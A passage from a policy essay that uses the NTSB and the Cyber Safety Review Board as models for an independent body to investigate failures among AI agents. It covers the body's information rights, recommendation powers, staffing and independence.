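On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. Within six weeks the NTSB had searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they had come much closer. The FAA ran the air traffic control and held these data, but had not acted on the pattern. It agreed to restrict the helicopter route only after the crash, when the NTSB, an outside agency, had counted the near misses and urgently recommended the restriction.

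The Cyber Safety Review Board tried to do similar work for computer security. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in the Department of Homeland Security in 2022. Its members were officials and technology company experts who served part-time, and it had no subpoena power. Biden's order told it to begin with SolarWinds, a large Russian hacking campaign, but the department sent it to study a flaw in widely used software instead, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds.

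It could still do good work. In 2024 it reported on Chinese hackers who had read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Under its questioning, Microsoft also corrected a public explanation of how the hackers had probably got in. The State Department had discovered the intrusion because it paid extra for detailed logs, which many other customers did not have.

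In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. They never finished their investigation of how another Chinese group got into American telephone networks. No law protected the board, so a short memo was enough to end its work. The NTSB has stronger protection, since its five members serve fixed terms and no more than three may belong to one party. Even so, President Trump removed its vice-chair in May 2025.

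Both boards took on events that someone had already recognised as a single accident or attack. A failure between AI agents might look like five unrelated faults, as the outages of November 2026 did. An investigator would need the right to look into a cluster of incidents before anyone had shown that they were connected.

### What a watcher for AI agents would need

The watcher would need a right to information from any organisation that supplies agents or runs them on a large scale, whatever the industry. Finding the contradictory plans for repo required answers from both the funds and the banks, and the European board would have had trouble finding them because it mostly sees totals. The watcher would need to know which models, forecasts and services the agents rely on, and to have companies run their agents through a shared scenario, but it would not need every log. It would also need a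 duty to search what it collects and publish what it finds, since the FAA already had 15,214 warnings in its own records, and American bank supervisors already had the figures on bond losses and uninsured deposits.

The watcher's recommendations should name a regulator, an action and a date, and the regulator should have to comply or explain publicly why it won't. The European board achieved more by naming six countries than by issuing a general warning, and the LDI funds were ready in 2026 because the recommendation contained a number. In the rare case that a regulator refuses and the danger is serious, the watcher should be able to order a few specific measures, such as a joint test or a slower rollout of updates. The Financial Policy Committee's power to direct the PRA and FCA is a reasonable model. A power to designate individual companies looks less useful, since the Council spent years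 on four companies and ended with none designated, and the companies involved in a failure between systems may each be too ordinary to designate.

The watcher would need permanent staff who understand how agents behave, working with people on loan from each sector regulator. The Bank's exercise relied on several authorities that knew their own firms. The insurance expert's dissents show what can go wrong when a general body outvotes its only specialist. Investigators should be full-time employees, as at the NTSB, because the cyber board's part-time members had other jobs, some at technology companies.

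Independence is the hardest of these to secure. A statute, fixed terms, funding that doesn't depend on the industry or a single minister, and a majority of voting members who don't run the agencies under review would all help. The removal at the NTSB shows that a determined president can overcome some of these protections. Publishing early also helps and is easy to do. The cyber board's report on Microsoft is still available, but its members lost their posts before publishing whatever they had found out about the telephone networks.
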